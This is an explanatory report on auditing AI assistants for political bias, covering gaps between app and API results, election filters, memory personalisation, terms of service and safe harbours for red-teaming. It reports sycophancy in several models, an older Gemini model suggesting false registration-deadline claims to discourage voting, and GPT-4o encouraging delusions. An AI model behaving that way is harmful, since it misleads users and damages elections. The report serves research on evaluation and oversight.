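| Output | Formatting, citations, possibly filters | Raw text | The formatting, but not the filters |

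An auditor who gets different answers from the app and the API can rule out a few of these layers, but not the model itself.

### The same questions by both routes

Wang and colleagues measured the combined effect of the layers. They tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini by putting identical questions to the web interface and to the closest matching model in the API. Any other difference between the two tests, such as a model update between them, could look like an effect of the interface. So their software opened every session for a question, waited until all of them were ready, and then submitted the question everywhere within seconds. They also turned off memory and, where possible, web search, and asked each question in a new chat. They ran the whole set five times between March and May 2026.

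The questions came from nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Most cover reasoning and general knowledge, but one covers social bias and another covers sycophancy. All seven systems scored lower in their interfaces than through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points and by 3.4 on average. The interfaces were also less consistent. When Wang and colleagues ran the same question twice, the results matched 96.9 percent of the time through the API and 94.8 percent in the interface.

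The difference between the API and the interface shows most clearly on single benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 Thinking on working out which person or thing a sentence refers to, it got 94 percent through the API and 75 percent in ChatGPT. They also write that moving from the API to the interface can lower scores as much as going back a whole model version. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the versions they compared were GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 with its reasoning turned off, and the newer one scored slightly lower on average.

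The social bias benchmark is known as BBQ. Each question describes a short scene with two people or groups and offers three answers, one for each of them and one for "Not enough information". A model that falls back on stereotypes will get some of these wrong. The average score was 93.3 percent through the API and 91.1 percent in the interface, which is a small drop, but it did not fall evenly:

| System | BBQ score through the API | BBQ score in ChatGPT |
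|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |

An auditor with only the API results would have concluded that GPT 5.4 Thinking was less biased than GPT 5.3 Instant, even though GPT 5.3 Instant was the less biased model in ChatGPT. The API lead is a little over one point on 200 questions, which is too small to support a strong conclusion, but published comparisons of models often rest on differences of about that size.

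The sycophancy results probably matter more for political audits than the BBQ results, because BBQ covers categories such as race, gender and class, none of them political. The sycophancy test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each post has a second version with the perspective reversed, so that the person asking is now in the wrong. A model that sides with the asker both times is just agreeing with whoever is talking. The seven systems avoided this in 79.1 percent of pairs through the API, but in only 67.2 percent in the interface. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure fell from 72.6 to 44.2 percent. For GPT 5.3 Instant, it rose slightly, by an amount that could be chance.

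If the pattern in the Reddit posts held for politics, Timoneda's API results would understate how much assistants shift their answers toward the user's views. That is a guess, because developers may have trained their models to be careful with questions about abortion but not with quarrels between flatmates. Auditors also cannot apply a standard correction, because the gap between API and interface ranged from zero on some benchmarks to 28 points on others and sometimes changed direction.

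Wang and colleagues tested whether an auditor could make the API behave like the app. For five of the systems, they placed copies of the developers' system prompts, which circulate online, before the API questions. The average gap between the API and the app, counting differences in either direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4.

Some large changes don't show in that average. On the sycophancy test, where a higher score is better, the copied prompt lowered Gemini 3 Flash Fast's score from 85.8 to 55.9, well below the real interface's 66.8. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 79.2 to 88.0, further from the interface's 68.1. On BBQ, the copied prompts brought four of the five systems closer to their interface scores. So system prompts do change the answers, but either the copies are incomplete or out of date, or some other layer also affects the answers, and an outsider can't tell which.

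The remaining controls had even less effect. Wang and colleagues varied the randomness of the answers for four models on two benchmarks, and accuracy did not change significantly in any of the eight tests. Varying the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in one of eight tests.

The study's main weakness is that Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the app and the API ran the same model. If ChatGPT was serving a different version, part of the gap comes from the difference between models. An auditor could still use the results to describe what users get, but would have trouble explaining why they get it. The researchers also tested only one type of paid account per company, so people on other plans may get something different. They turned off memory and most tools, so the app they compared with the API lacked its most distinctive features.

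### Filters that only the product has

The clearest political example of a gap between app and API is from 2024. That spring, the research group AI Forensics and the Dutch public broadcaster showed that chatbots would write propaganda strategies for the European election. Google responded by making Gemini refuse questions about elections. In July, for *Chatbots*, Romano, Stanusch and colleagues typed 100 questions about the European and American elections into Gemini's web version, in five languages. Gemini refused all but two, both requests in German for the latest election news, which it answered with mostly irrelevant YouTube Music links.

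Gemini's web version had begun to refuse all ten English prompts that Romano and colleagues used to ask for campaign strategies. When they sent the same prompts to three Gemini models through the API, none of the models refused any. One prompt asked how to discourage Dutch people from voting, and an older Gemini model suggested spreading false claims about registration deadlines, among other things.

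Anyone who measured Gemini's politics through the API that summer would have scored answers that Gemini's users never received. An auditor who tested only the web version might have made the opposite mistake and concluded that Google had trained the model to stay out of politics, when the model would readily help with a campaign.

Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, call this kind of filter "active moderation", to distinguish it from changes made by training. The filter on Microsoft's Copilot was crude. Copilot refused 90 percent of questions about the European election in English but only 28 percent in German. Across five languages, it refused 81 percent of prompts containing "European parliamentary" and 62 percent of the same prompts with "Euro" instead. ChatGPT, tested at the same time, had no separate election filter. These products have since changed and the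 percentages are out of date, but an API test still can't detect this kind of filter.

A flat refusal is at least easy to count. It is much harder to compare the two routes when the product merely answers more cautiously. In October 2025 Lipphardt and colleagues put 100 sensitive statements to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by both routes. A fifth of the statements concerned politics, ranging from "How can I join the BLM movement?" to "What happened in Tiananmen Square?" Judges then looked at each pair of replies and decided which was more moderated, meaning roughly more filtered or guarded. There were three sets of judgments, one from two of the authors working together and two from language models:

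| Judge | Gemini: web reply more moderated | Gemini: API reply more moderated | ChatGPT: web reply more moderated | ChatGPT: API reply more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the authors | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

The paper's abstract leads with GPT-4o's figures and describes them as the share of replies with moderation, 18 percent on the web compared with 9 percent for Gemini and 13 percent for ChatGPT through the API. But the figures come from GPT-4o's comparisons of pairs of replies, and it found no difference in about 70 percent of the pairs.

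All three rows show more moderation on the web, but they disagree so much about the amount that they support little beyond that direction. On moderation, pairs of judges had a Cohen's kappa between 0.04 and 0.28, where 0 means they agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. The human verdicts differ between web and API by two statements in a hundred for each product. Even the direction is not quite certain. A classifier that Lipphardt and colleagues trained to recognise censored replies flagged more of ChatGPT's replies on the web (86 percent) than through the API (26 percent), but more of Gemini's through the API (89 percent) than on the web (78 percent).

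Another limitation of the design is that Lipphardt and colleagues collected only one reply per statement by each route. A model rarely gives the same reply twice, so some of the pairs would have differed even if both replies had come from the same interface. Estimating how many would require a second reply by each route.

The difference in length is more certain, because measuring it doesn't require a judge. Gemini's API replies were on average 34 percent longer than its web replies, while ChatGPT's web replies were about twice as long as its API replies. Part of this may come from the set-up, since the API received the instruction "You are an expert at responding to statements" as a system prompt, whereas on the web it was the start of the user's message. But length alone can change a score in a political audit, because a longer answer has more room for the other side's arguments.

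### An API model meant to match ChatGPT

OpenAI has offered researchers two API models that, according to its documentation, were meant for evaluating how ChatGPT behaves. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether the models served that purpose. Their study was about delusion rather than politics, though the test conversations included conspiracy theories about vaccines and weather control. A language model played a user sliding into delusional beliefs, and ChatGPT had 20 turns to encourage or resist them. The researchers ran 14 scenarios with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both the API and the chat interface, for 56 conversations in all. Research assistants graded every reply for sycophancy, pushback and six other behaviours.

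ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app. Harmful behaviours, weighted by severity, were nearly twice as frequent in the API version, and the app version referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the API version behaved better. Testing both models only through the API would therefore have correctly ranked ChatGPT-5 above ChatGPT-4o but exaggerated how much OpenAI had improved its product.

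The study used only fourteen scenarios, and its graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 between their scores for individual behaviours. The fourfold design still makes the result hard to dismiss. The errors for the two models went in different directions, which would not have happened if the API were simply a blunter version of the product.

### Memory, or why there is no single product to test

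The researchers in all these comparisons tried to exclude personalisation. Wang and colleagues disabled it, Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, and Lipphardt and colleagues cleared the browser between questions. They had good reasons, but for people who use ChatGPT every day, its memory draws on earlier conversations to shape later answers, even when they never asked it to remember anything.

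This makes it unclear what an auditor should test. A new account shows what a newcomer gets. The users invented by Karadal and Keküllüoğlu and by Timoneda show how an assistant responds to explicitly stated politics, but not how it responds to a real person's two years of recipes, work emails and medical worries. Columbia Journalism Review noted in an article on chatbots' memory that no study had directly tested how personalisation affects the news and news sources people see.

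The Princeton audit tested ChatGPT through people's real accounts. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants first described their politics in a survey, which the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT a set of questions through their accounts. The questions covered candidates' positions (such as where Ohio's Senate candidates stood on corporate corruption), the effects of the tariffs, local election news, and advice on how to vote. Participants read the answers and could hide any part of them before anything went to the researchers.

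The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each model received the four answers together in random order, with no indication of which had used memory. A model that leans left will probably skew all four ratings in much the same way, so comparing the ratings removes most of that error.

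Asking twice in each setting supplies what Lipphardt and colleagues lacked, a measure of how much ChatGPT's answers vary for no reason. Suppose one user's answers rate −2 and −1 with memory on, and 0 and −1 with memory off. Each answer with memory can be set against each answer without it, which gives four gaps:

| | Memory off: 0 | Memory off: −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory on: −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Memory on: −1 | 1 | 0 |

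The average gap across settings is (2 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 1. Within settings, the two answers with memory are 1 apart, and so are the two without, so the average gap there is also 1. The memory effect is the first average minus the second, 1 − 1 = 0. (The project's summary describes the baseline as the gap between the two answers without memory only, which here gives zero as well.)

The measured effect is zero, even though the answers with memory average −1.5 and the others −0.5, because ChatGPT also produced answers a full point apart when nothing had changed between them. For this user, the difference could easily be luck. If both ratings had been −2 with memory and 0 without, the gap across settings would be 2, the gap within them 0, and the measured effect 2. One user is too few to conclude much either way. Over many users, the average gap across settings should equal the average gap within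 them if memory makes no difference, because all four of each user's answers would then be produced in effectively the same way.

The gap between answers with and without memory was the larger, by 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. This is equivalent to memory moving one answer in ten by one point. If memory had no real effect, a difference at least this large would occur less than one time in a thousand. Memory changed answers to questions about the news the most.

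The project's summary says that personalised answers "contain more partisan slant", but this number can't show that. It measures how far apart the ratings are, not how far they are from neutral. In one of the project's examples, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug prices asked whom to vote for in the Senate race. The answer was rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so memory moved the answer toward this user's party by making it more balanced.

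In a separate calculation, memory moved answers an average of 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. The statistical support for this shift is weaker, at the usual 5% significance threshold. The slant seems to lie in what the answers emphasise, since the project found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu had also found differences of emphasis. The judges found only two outright endorsements, both with memory on.

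The average effect is small, much smaller than the shifts in Timoneda's scripted conversations or the shifts left and right that Törnberg and Schimmel produced with one sentence. The scales and questions differ, so the effects can't be compared exactly. Still, it is reasonable to expect a smaller effect from a memory that may never have recorded a user's politics than from a user who states them. The Princeton numbers should be fairly reassuring to people who worry that ChatGPT gives every voter a different version of the campaign.

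But an average can hide a few large effects. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The project chose this example for display, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

The results are preliminary. The project published them within a week because of the election, and it warns that the numbers may change as it refines the methods and data. The participants agreed to let a research extension use their ChatGPT accounts, and they may have told ChatGPT more or less about themselves than other users have. Even with memory off, the model often has access to a user's full name, approximate location and data on how they use the product. Anything it infers from these would affect all four answers and cancel out of the comparison. The audit therefore measures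 what memory adds, and the total effect of personalisation could be larger.

### What developers would have to disclose

The Princeton researchers know which party each participant supports, but not whether ChatGPT had this information. An answer that moved toward the Democrats might have drawn on a remembered remark about Trump, on the fact that the user teaches at a school in Detroit, or on nothing political at all. To find out which, the researchers would need to see the text that memory and account data added to the question before it reached the model. Developers have a sound privacy reason not to give this text to researchers, but the reason does not apply to the user, who supplied most of it. If ChatGPT showed users the text it had drawn on for a given answer, participants in an audit could read it, remove anything they wanted to keep private and pass on the rest, as they did with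 the answers.

Most of the other puzzles come from not knowing which configuration produced an answer. Wang and colleagues could not say whether their 3.4 points came from a different model, a different system prompt or something else. A developer could attach a record to each answer with the exact model version, the settings, the tools that ran, and the versions of the system prompt and filters. The record should also show whether a router passed the question to another model. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI sends some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, and that researchers cannot test this at scale. An auditor could check whether the app and the API had the same set-up without seeing the contents of the prompt or filters, as long as the record included a code that changed whenever they did.

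Even with such records, auditors would be pasting questions into a browser. Romano and colleagues asked in 2024 for an API through which researchers could test the filters, and Stanusch and colleagues described research access a year later as "currently rare". Auditors need an interface that takes questions from a program but sends them through everything the app uses, including its instructions, filters, search and routing. It should accept invented memories, so that a researcher can give each of a thousand fictional users a different history. It should also let researchers switch off one layer at a time, because they can't otherwise tell which layer causes a difference.

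One argument against opening up the filters is that people would learn to get around them. Romano and colleagues reply that a determined propagandist would find it easier to run an open model without any filters. This reply is convincing for election questions. It is less convincing for filters against cyberattacks or biological weapons, where the best closed models can do more than the open ones. But nobody needs to switch off those filters to study political bias.

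OpenAI's reply to Convovo further weakens the case for refusing access. A developer can fairly object that API results don't describe its product. But if it keeps making that objection while the API is the only practical way to run a large test, it should publish results from the product itself or let others collect them.

Researchers would have to check any such interface before relying on it, because OpenAI's earlier API models matched ChatGPT so badly. They could use the Princeton calculation. An auditor would put a few hundred political questions twice through the app and twice through the research interface, rate the answers, and subtract the average gap between runs on the same interface from the average gap between the two interfaces. A result close to zero would mean that the research interface differs from the app no more than the app differs from itself between runs. The same check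 works on today's APIs, though it takes some tedious pasting. An auditor can run the large experiment through the API, repeat a sample of it in the app, and publish the API result as a finding about the assistant only if the two agree.

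## Getting permission to test, and recording how answers change

Repeating part of an API test in the app takes hundreds of questions, so it makes sense for an auditor to write a script to ask them. Using that script on ChatGPT, Claude or Grok will probably break the terms of service, the contract users accept when they open an account.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect in January, and ConductAtlas' archived copy, *OpenAI Terms of Use*, has the same text in October. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) contain similar rules. (SpaceXSI, Grok's developer, was formerly called xAI.) Google's general terms have a looser rule, which refers to the files where websites list what software may visit them.

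| Developer | What users may not do | Exceptions in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "programmatically extract data or Output" (output is whatever the assistant writes) | None |
| Anthropic | Use the service "through automated or non-human means" | An API key, or Anthropic's explicit permission |
| SpaceXSI | Use the service through "unauthorized automated or non-human means" | Authorisation from the company |
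| Google | Use automated access "in violation of the machine-readable instructions on our web pages" | Whatever those instructions allow |

Read literally, OpenAI's rule covers even the browser extension that the Princeton researchers used. OpenAI may have agreed to that study, or may not mind it, but an auditor planning a similar one can't tell from the terms whether it would be allowed.

Developers want scripts to use the API. OpenAI's *Business Terms* ban extracting data by any method "other than as permitted through the APIs". Yet when Convovo published results obtained through the API, OpenAI dismissed them. API users face restrictions too. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses allow the company to slow down or block particular questions and answers without notice if it believes a customer has broken the rules. An auditor could easily mistake such a block for a refusal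 by the model.

Some clauses affect bias researchers more than most users. Anthropic prohibits conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Publishing evidence that Claude is slanted would expose it to such harm. Anthropic may never have meant the clause to apply to researchers, but a university's lawyers will read it as written. Both OpenAI and Anthropic require accurate registration details and forbid sharing a login, which makes it awkward to give each invented user a separate account.

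Grok has two sets of rules, because SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers do not apply to the version inside X, Musk's social network. X threatens suspension or a permanent ban for browser scripting and scraping. According to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*, the network's 2026 terms also set in advance the damages owed for large-scale access.

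In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared five developers' terms as of November 2025. Google had spread its rules over several documents, and it was hard to tell which applied to Gemini. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibited uses that undermine democratic processes. An auditor who asks an assistant for a plan to discourage voters, as Romano and colleagues did, is therefore requesting something these terms forbid, even if the aim is to see whether the assistant refuses. OpenAI allowed national security uses after "review and approval", but Davidson and colleagues found no link for requesting it. They did not interview affected researchers, so their paper shows where the terms leave researchers exposed, but not how many studies the terms have hindered.

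### What stopped a study of health advice

The best first-hand account of these obstacles is *Testing the Black Box* (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, 2026), a study meant to find out whether assistants give different health advice to different people. The researchers invented users who differed in location, browsing, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned questionnaires about vaccination and reproductive health into multi-turn conversations. They ended up publishing a description of five barriers instead of a comparison of the advice each user received.

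Researchers can deal with two of these problems, both familiar from political audits, by designing better tests. Plain factual questions got much the same answer for everyone, which hid the sycophancy that emerged over a longer conversation. Scripted conversations like Timoneda's are one solution. Scoring was also difficult, because a reply can be accurate and still reassure somebody who ought to see a doctor, and a language model used as a judge may give agreeable answers high marks if it has learned to favor them.

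Researchers need the developer's help with the rest. Gorijavolu and colleagues could not find out which facts about a user affect the answers. These might include location, cookies, device, subscription, account history and memory. Researchers also can't always reset a session to a clean state, so if two accounts get different answers, the cause might be any of these factors or chance.

Access was the next barrier. Besides the terms of service, the researchers list rate limits, bot detection, puzzles that check whether a visitor is human, and fingerprinting, which recognises a device even after its user logs out. Courts generally treat a breach of terms as a civil matter, but a company can still close accounts, block a network address, send legal threats or sue. Finally, the products changed, and they had no version number that anyone could use to repeat the test on the same system.

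Gorijavolu and colleagues report their experience and give no measurements. They do not name the assistants they tried or count blocked sessions, so nobody can use the paper to rank developers. But the access and version problems are not specific to health.

### Why developers restrict scripts

Developers have good reasons to restrict scripts in general. Spammers and hackers use them too. Competitors can use scripts to collect a model's answers and train their own model on them, which is called distillation. SpaceXSI bans distillation by name, and OpenAI forbids using output to develop competing models. Every answer also uses computing power, and a script that runs all night could cost the developer far more than a subscriber's flat monthly fee. SpaceXSI reserves the right to limit use "to accommodate system resources or usage needs".

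Preventing people from copying a model is a weak reason to block an audit. If an auditor asks fifty political questions two hundred times each, most of the answers will repeat one another, which makes them poor training material. Anyone willing to break the terms can already buy millions of varied answers through the API. Developers can more reasonably object to the cost of scripted use of the app, but auditors could pay API prices for it.

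Abuse is the hardest objection to answer, because a developer that sees ten thousand automated questions can't easily tell who sent them or why. Vetted accounts would help. The developer would check who a researcher is, let that person's account run scripts within agreed limits, and keep an audit log of everything the account asked so that it could look for misuse afterwards. Gorijavolu and colleagues want access programmes with rate limits, privacy safeguards and audit logs, which would let outside teams test the product as users see it.

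The developer knows who holds a vetted account, so it could give auditors better answers than it gives everybody else, or read the log and fix only its answers to the questions they asked. To check for this, auditors would have to repeat some of their questions from ordinary accounts that the developer doesn't know are theirs. They would then need the developer to promise not to punish them if it finds out.

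### The safe harbour proposal

Such a promise is called a safe harbour. In 2024, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, launched an open letter asking AI companies to offer one. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) Kapoor and Narayanan, who had criticised the East Anglia study the year before, signed the announcement.

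Under the proposal, a company would promise not to sue people for good-faith research (the legal half) or suspend their accounts for it (the technical half). In return, researchers would protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, as published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, extends the protection to research "even when it exposes a company to criticism". This matters more for bias audits than for most research, because any finding of bias is a criticism of the company.

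Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside researchers. According to the brief, AI companies often block safety research through their terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the speaker said that researchers also fear losing the chance of a job at these companies. It is hard to know how many studies such fears have prevented, because researchers rarely publish the ideas they dropped.

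Some developers offer researcher access programmes instead. OpenAI and Anthropic have given approved researchers free API credits, which lower the cost of a study but don't let anyone run a script in the app. The paper behind the open letter, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, calls access programmes an inadequate substitute because they reach a narrow group of people, are underfunded and are not independent of the companies' interests.

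More than two years later, none of the four rules on automated use in the table above makes an exception for research. Anthropic can give explicit permission. SpaceXSI can authorise a script, and it lets people bypass its safeguards if they belong to an official red team or have its written consent. Neither company has to agree, and neither explains in these rules what would persuade it to. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research, which SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes as a shared framework of authorisation and legal protection. It helps an auditor only if the audited developer adopts it.

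American law gives bias researchers less protection than it gives security researchers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, copyright law has a safe harbour for security research but probably still prohibits breaking encryption or digital locks for AI research with any other purpose. Most political audits involve only asking the model questions, so they break no locks. An auditor who bypassed a filter to see what the model would otherwise have written might face more legal risk.

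Davidson and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, a standard "Research Use" addendum to every developer's terms. It would permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, with "appropriate ethical oversight". They base the idea on the licences under which universities already use commercial software and data. With a common text, researchers would not have to study five contracts before each project. But if ethical oversight means a university ethics board, the addendum would exclude journalists and companies such as NewsGuard, who have done a good share of the political audits so far.

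### What happened to social media research

A voluntary programme can also end. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) describes how social media researchers lost much of their access to posts through the platforms' APIs. Twitter opened a track for academics in 2021, but closed it and ended free access in 2023, when Musk owned the company. Research projects stopped partway through, and Botometer, a widely used research tool, also shut down. Researchers could still buy 10,000 posts for $100 a month or two million for $5,000.

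Other platforms still gave researchers access, but set the conditions themselves. Meta built a new library for academics and, in August 2024, closed CrowdTangle, which many of them relied on. Reddit's programme excluded researchers without an institution and, by Burnat and Davidson's count, approved about 34 percent of applications. It also required researchers to let Reddit's staff review their work before publication. An outside auditor of ChatGPT who accepted a similar condition would lose much of their independence.

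The platforms gave privacy as a reason for these limits while selling far more data to commercial partners. Burnat and Davidson conclude that the real motives were economic. Privacy can't have been the whole explanation, but they may be too quick to dismiss it, because a company can care about privacy and still trust a large customer under contract more than a researcher it doesn't know.

The privacy argument is weaker still for testing an assistant, because a script that questions Claude collects only the answers to the auditor's own questions, whereas social media researchers wanted posts that other people had written. This reasoning does not cover records of what real users ask. The sudden end of Twitter's academic track is still a relevant precedent, because a study of how answers change over several years needs access that lasts as long as the study. Legal rights to data might be more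 durable than promises, though Burnat and Davidson found that every platform fell short of some of Europe's rules.

### Answers that change without notice

Even an auditor with full permission is testing a product that keeps changing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that the model had begun to flatter them. People noticed because flattery can turn up in any conversation. If an update made an assistant more reluctant to discuss immigration, it might take months for anyone to notice, and by then nobody could test the old version.

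The developers do not promise in their terms to warn users before changing how their assistants answer. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of changes to its terms that materially harm users, but it makes no such commitment about changes to ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic reserves the right to modify its services "at any time without notice to you".

Metaxa and Engler argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026) that single audits can't keep up with changes in assistants' answers. They cite a March 2026 poll in which 46 percent of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally. A voter who asks ChatGPT whether they can vote in a state's primary may get a different answer than they would have a week earlier. If scholars later want to know whether such answers affected turnout, they will have no record of what people were told at the time. Metaxa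 and Engler want researchers to put a wide range of questions to assistants every day or every week and keep all the answers. The record would expose undisclosed changes, allow fair comparisons between developers, and provide the data on assistants' answers that any later study of effects on voters would need.

Developers won't necessarily have the old answers either. By default, SpaceXSI deletes its business customers' questions and answers within 30 days.

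A few teams already do this kind of monitoring. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie, Metaxa and colleagues built AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals on more than 400 social issues. Their opening example is DeepSeek, which responded differently in February and April 2025 to a request to repeat information from Wikipedia's page on Taiwan. Two replies could differ by chance, so the strength of the example depends on the repeated measurements behind it. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on the field, treats the monitoring as proof that developers make unannounced moderation choices on political topics.

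An MIT project questioned 12 models through the 2024 American campaign. According to Science (2025), their answers shifted noticeably at times that matched model updates and election events. When an update and a big news story arrive in the same week, researchers can't tell from the answers alone which one caused the change. One remedy is to include questions that the news can't affect, such as whether a flat tax is fair in principle. If those answers also shift, the update is the more likely cause.

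Some answers should also change over time. *Changing Tunes*, a 2026 study of political drift in models from three developers, bases its questions on real changes in regulation, so a model's answer may differ from an earlier one because it reflects the new rule.

### How many replies it takes to notice a change

Suppose an assistant refuses a certain question 10 percent of the time, and after an update it refuses 20 percent of the time. An auditor wants to detect this by comparing a batch of replies from before the update with an equal batch from after it. The usual standards are 5 percent significance, meaning that the test raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed, and 80 percent power, meaning that it catches a real rise of this size four times in five. The number of replies in each batch is then roughly

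n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.10)² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. The middle bracket measures how much refusals vary by chance. The bottom of the fraction is the square of the change, so detecting a small change requires a much larger sample.

So the auditor needs about 200 replies per question, and fifty questions need about 10,000 replies per round. At 150 queries every three hours, the limit that Wang and colleagues set themselves, one account can ask 1,200 questions a day and needs more than eight days for a round. Other goals take more time or much less:

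| What the auditor wants to detect | Replies per question, per round | Replies for fifty questions | Time on one account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rise from 10% to 20% on each question | 200 | 10,000 | 8.3 days |
| The same, with a stricter threshold because there are fifty tests | 430 | 21,500 | 18 days |
| A rise from 10% to 15% on each question | 680 | 34,000 | 28 days |
| A rise from 10% to 20% in the average over all fifty questions | 4 | 200 | 4 hours |

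The threshold is stricter because fifty tests at the 5 percent level would produce two or three false alarms on average, even if the developer had changed nothing.

The model may also change during the eight days. If an update halfway through the first round raises the refusal rate from 10 to 20 percent, the first round will average 15 percent and the second 20 percent. The auditor will then be looking for a difference of five points instead of the real ten, and 200 replies per question will detect it only about a quarter of the time. If each reply carried a version number, the auditor could group the replies by version and lose much less statistical power.

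Ten accounts would finish a round in about 20 hours. But OpenAI forbids users to circumvent its rate limits, and spreading a test over many accounts could break that rule. Different accounts may also get different versions of the assistant while a developer is testing a change.

An auditor with a single account could run a smaller test every day, collecting four replies to each of the fifty questions in four hours and tracking the average. Even if the developer has changed nothing, comparing each day's average with the previous day's at the 5 percent level will give a false alarm about every three weeks. After an alarm, the auditor should therefore run the large test before publishing anything. The daily average would also miss a change that affected only one or two questions, such as a new filter on one candidate's name.

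The numbers in the table cover one assistant in one language, with no invented users. Adding invented users with five political identities would multiply every number by five. *LLM Civic Discourse* warns that such studies will sometimes be prohibitively expensive and suggests that institutions share the work.

### Version records and retired models

To compare the app with the API, auditors need developers to attach a record of versions and settings to each answer. That record would also show when the product had changed. Gorijavolu and colleagues ask for stable version identifiers and public change logs that cover the model, its safety measures and its personalisation. An auditor who saw refusals double on October 3 could then look up what the developer did that day.

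A dated log entry such as "changed the handling of questions about candidates" would show an auditor when the change happened and what it concerned, without revealing the filter. This would address developers' possible objection that a detailed log would help people get around the filters. Developers could also object that they change something almost constantly, but they could log small experiments as experiments, with the share of users who saw them.

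Gorijavolu and colleagues compare this with medicine, where a clinical trial specifies the exact dose or device version, and American and European rules provide for monitoring after a product goes on sale. They call medical device regulation an imperfect analogy. It fits politics less well than health because many people would object to a government agency deciding which changes in an assistant's political answers count as harmful, though reporting a version number doesn't require that judgment.

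Auditors also need continued access to retired models, such as the older Grok in Timoneda's comparison. A critic could then rerun the test with better questions or check whether a scoring rule had produced the result. The objection is that keeping a model ready to answer ties up expensive computers. But researchers don't need instant answers, so a developer could load an old model for a few days a year and run everyone's questions together. A developer could also publish the weights, as xAI did with Grok 2.

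Either method restores only the model. To recreate what users saw, a developer would also have to keep the old system prompt and filters. Nobody can restore the web pages the assistant would have found on a given day, so auditors have to save search-based answers as the assistant gives them.

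## Finding out the rules the assistant follows

A change log may show that a developer altered something on the day its assistant started refusing questions about immigration. But to tell whether the developer intended the refusals, an auditor also needs to know the rules the developer gave the assistant.

Developers write an assistant's rules in several places. A behaviour specification describes in general terms how a company's models should behave. System prompts, filters and guidelines for human raters apply that description to particular products and situations. Sometimes a government asks for a change to the rules, and the only record may be an unpublished letter.

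### What OpenAI tells its models about politics

OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it announced that anyone could copy and reuse the February 2025 version, and it released some of the prompts it uses to check whether its models comply. It doesn't publish a blog post for every later update, so an auditor should note the date of the version they test against.

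That version's rules on politics were strongly worded. Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won’t censor viewpoints* quotes one against steering users "in pursuit of an agenda" and another against avoiding topics in ways that "may shut out some viewpoints from public life".

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped most of its guidance on style but kept the guidance on objectivity. Under the current rule, as summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective, but it should not infer that they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates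 Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

The words "explicitly ask" matter because OpenAI ranks its defaults by how easily a user can override them. A hint is enough to override the weakest, which are called guidelines. In the February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate cancels the guideline against swearing. Objectivity is a stronger default, so a user has to ask explicitly to override it. If it were only a guideline, a user's complaint about Democrats might be enough of a hint for the model to side with Republicans.

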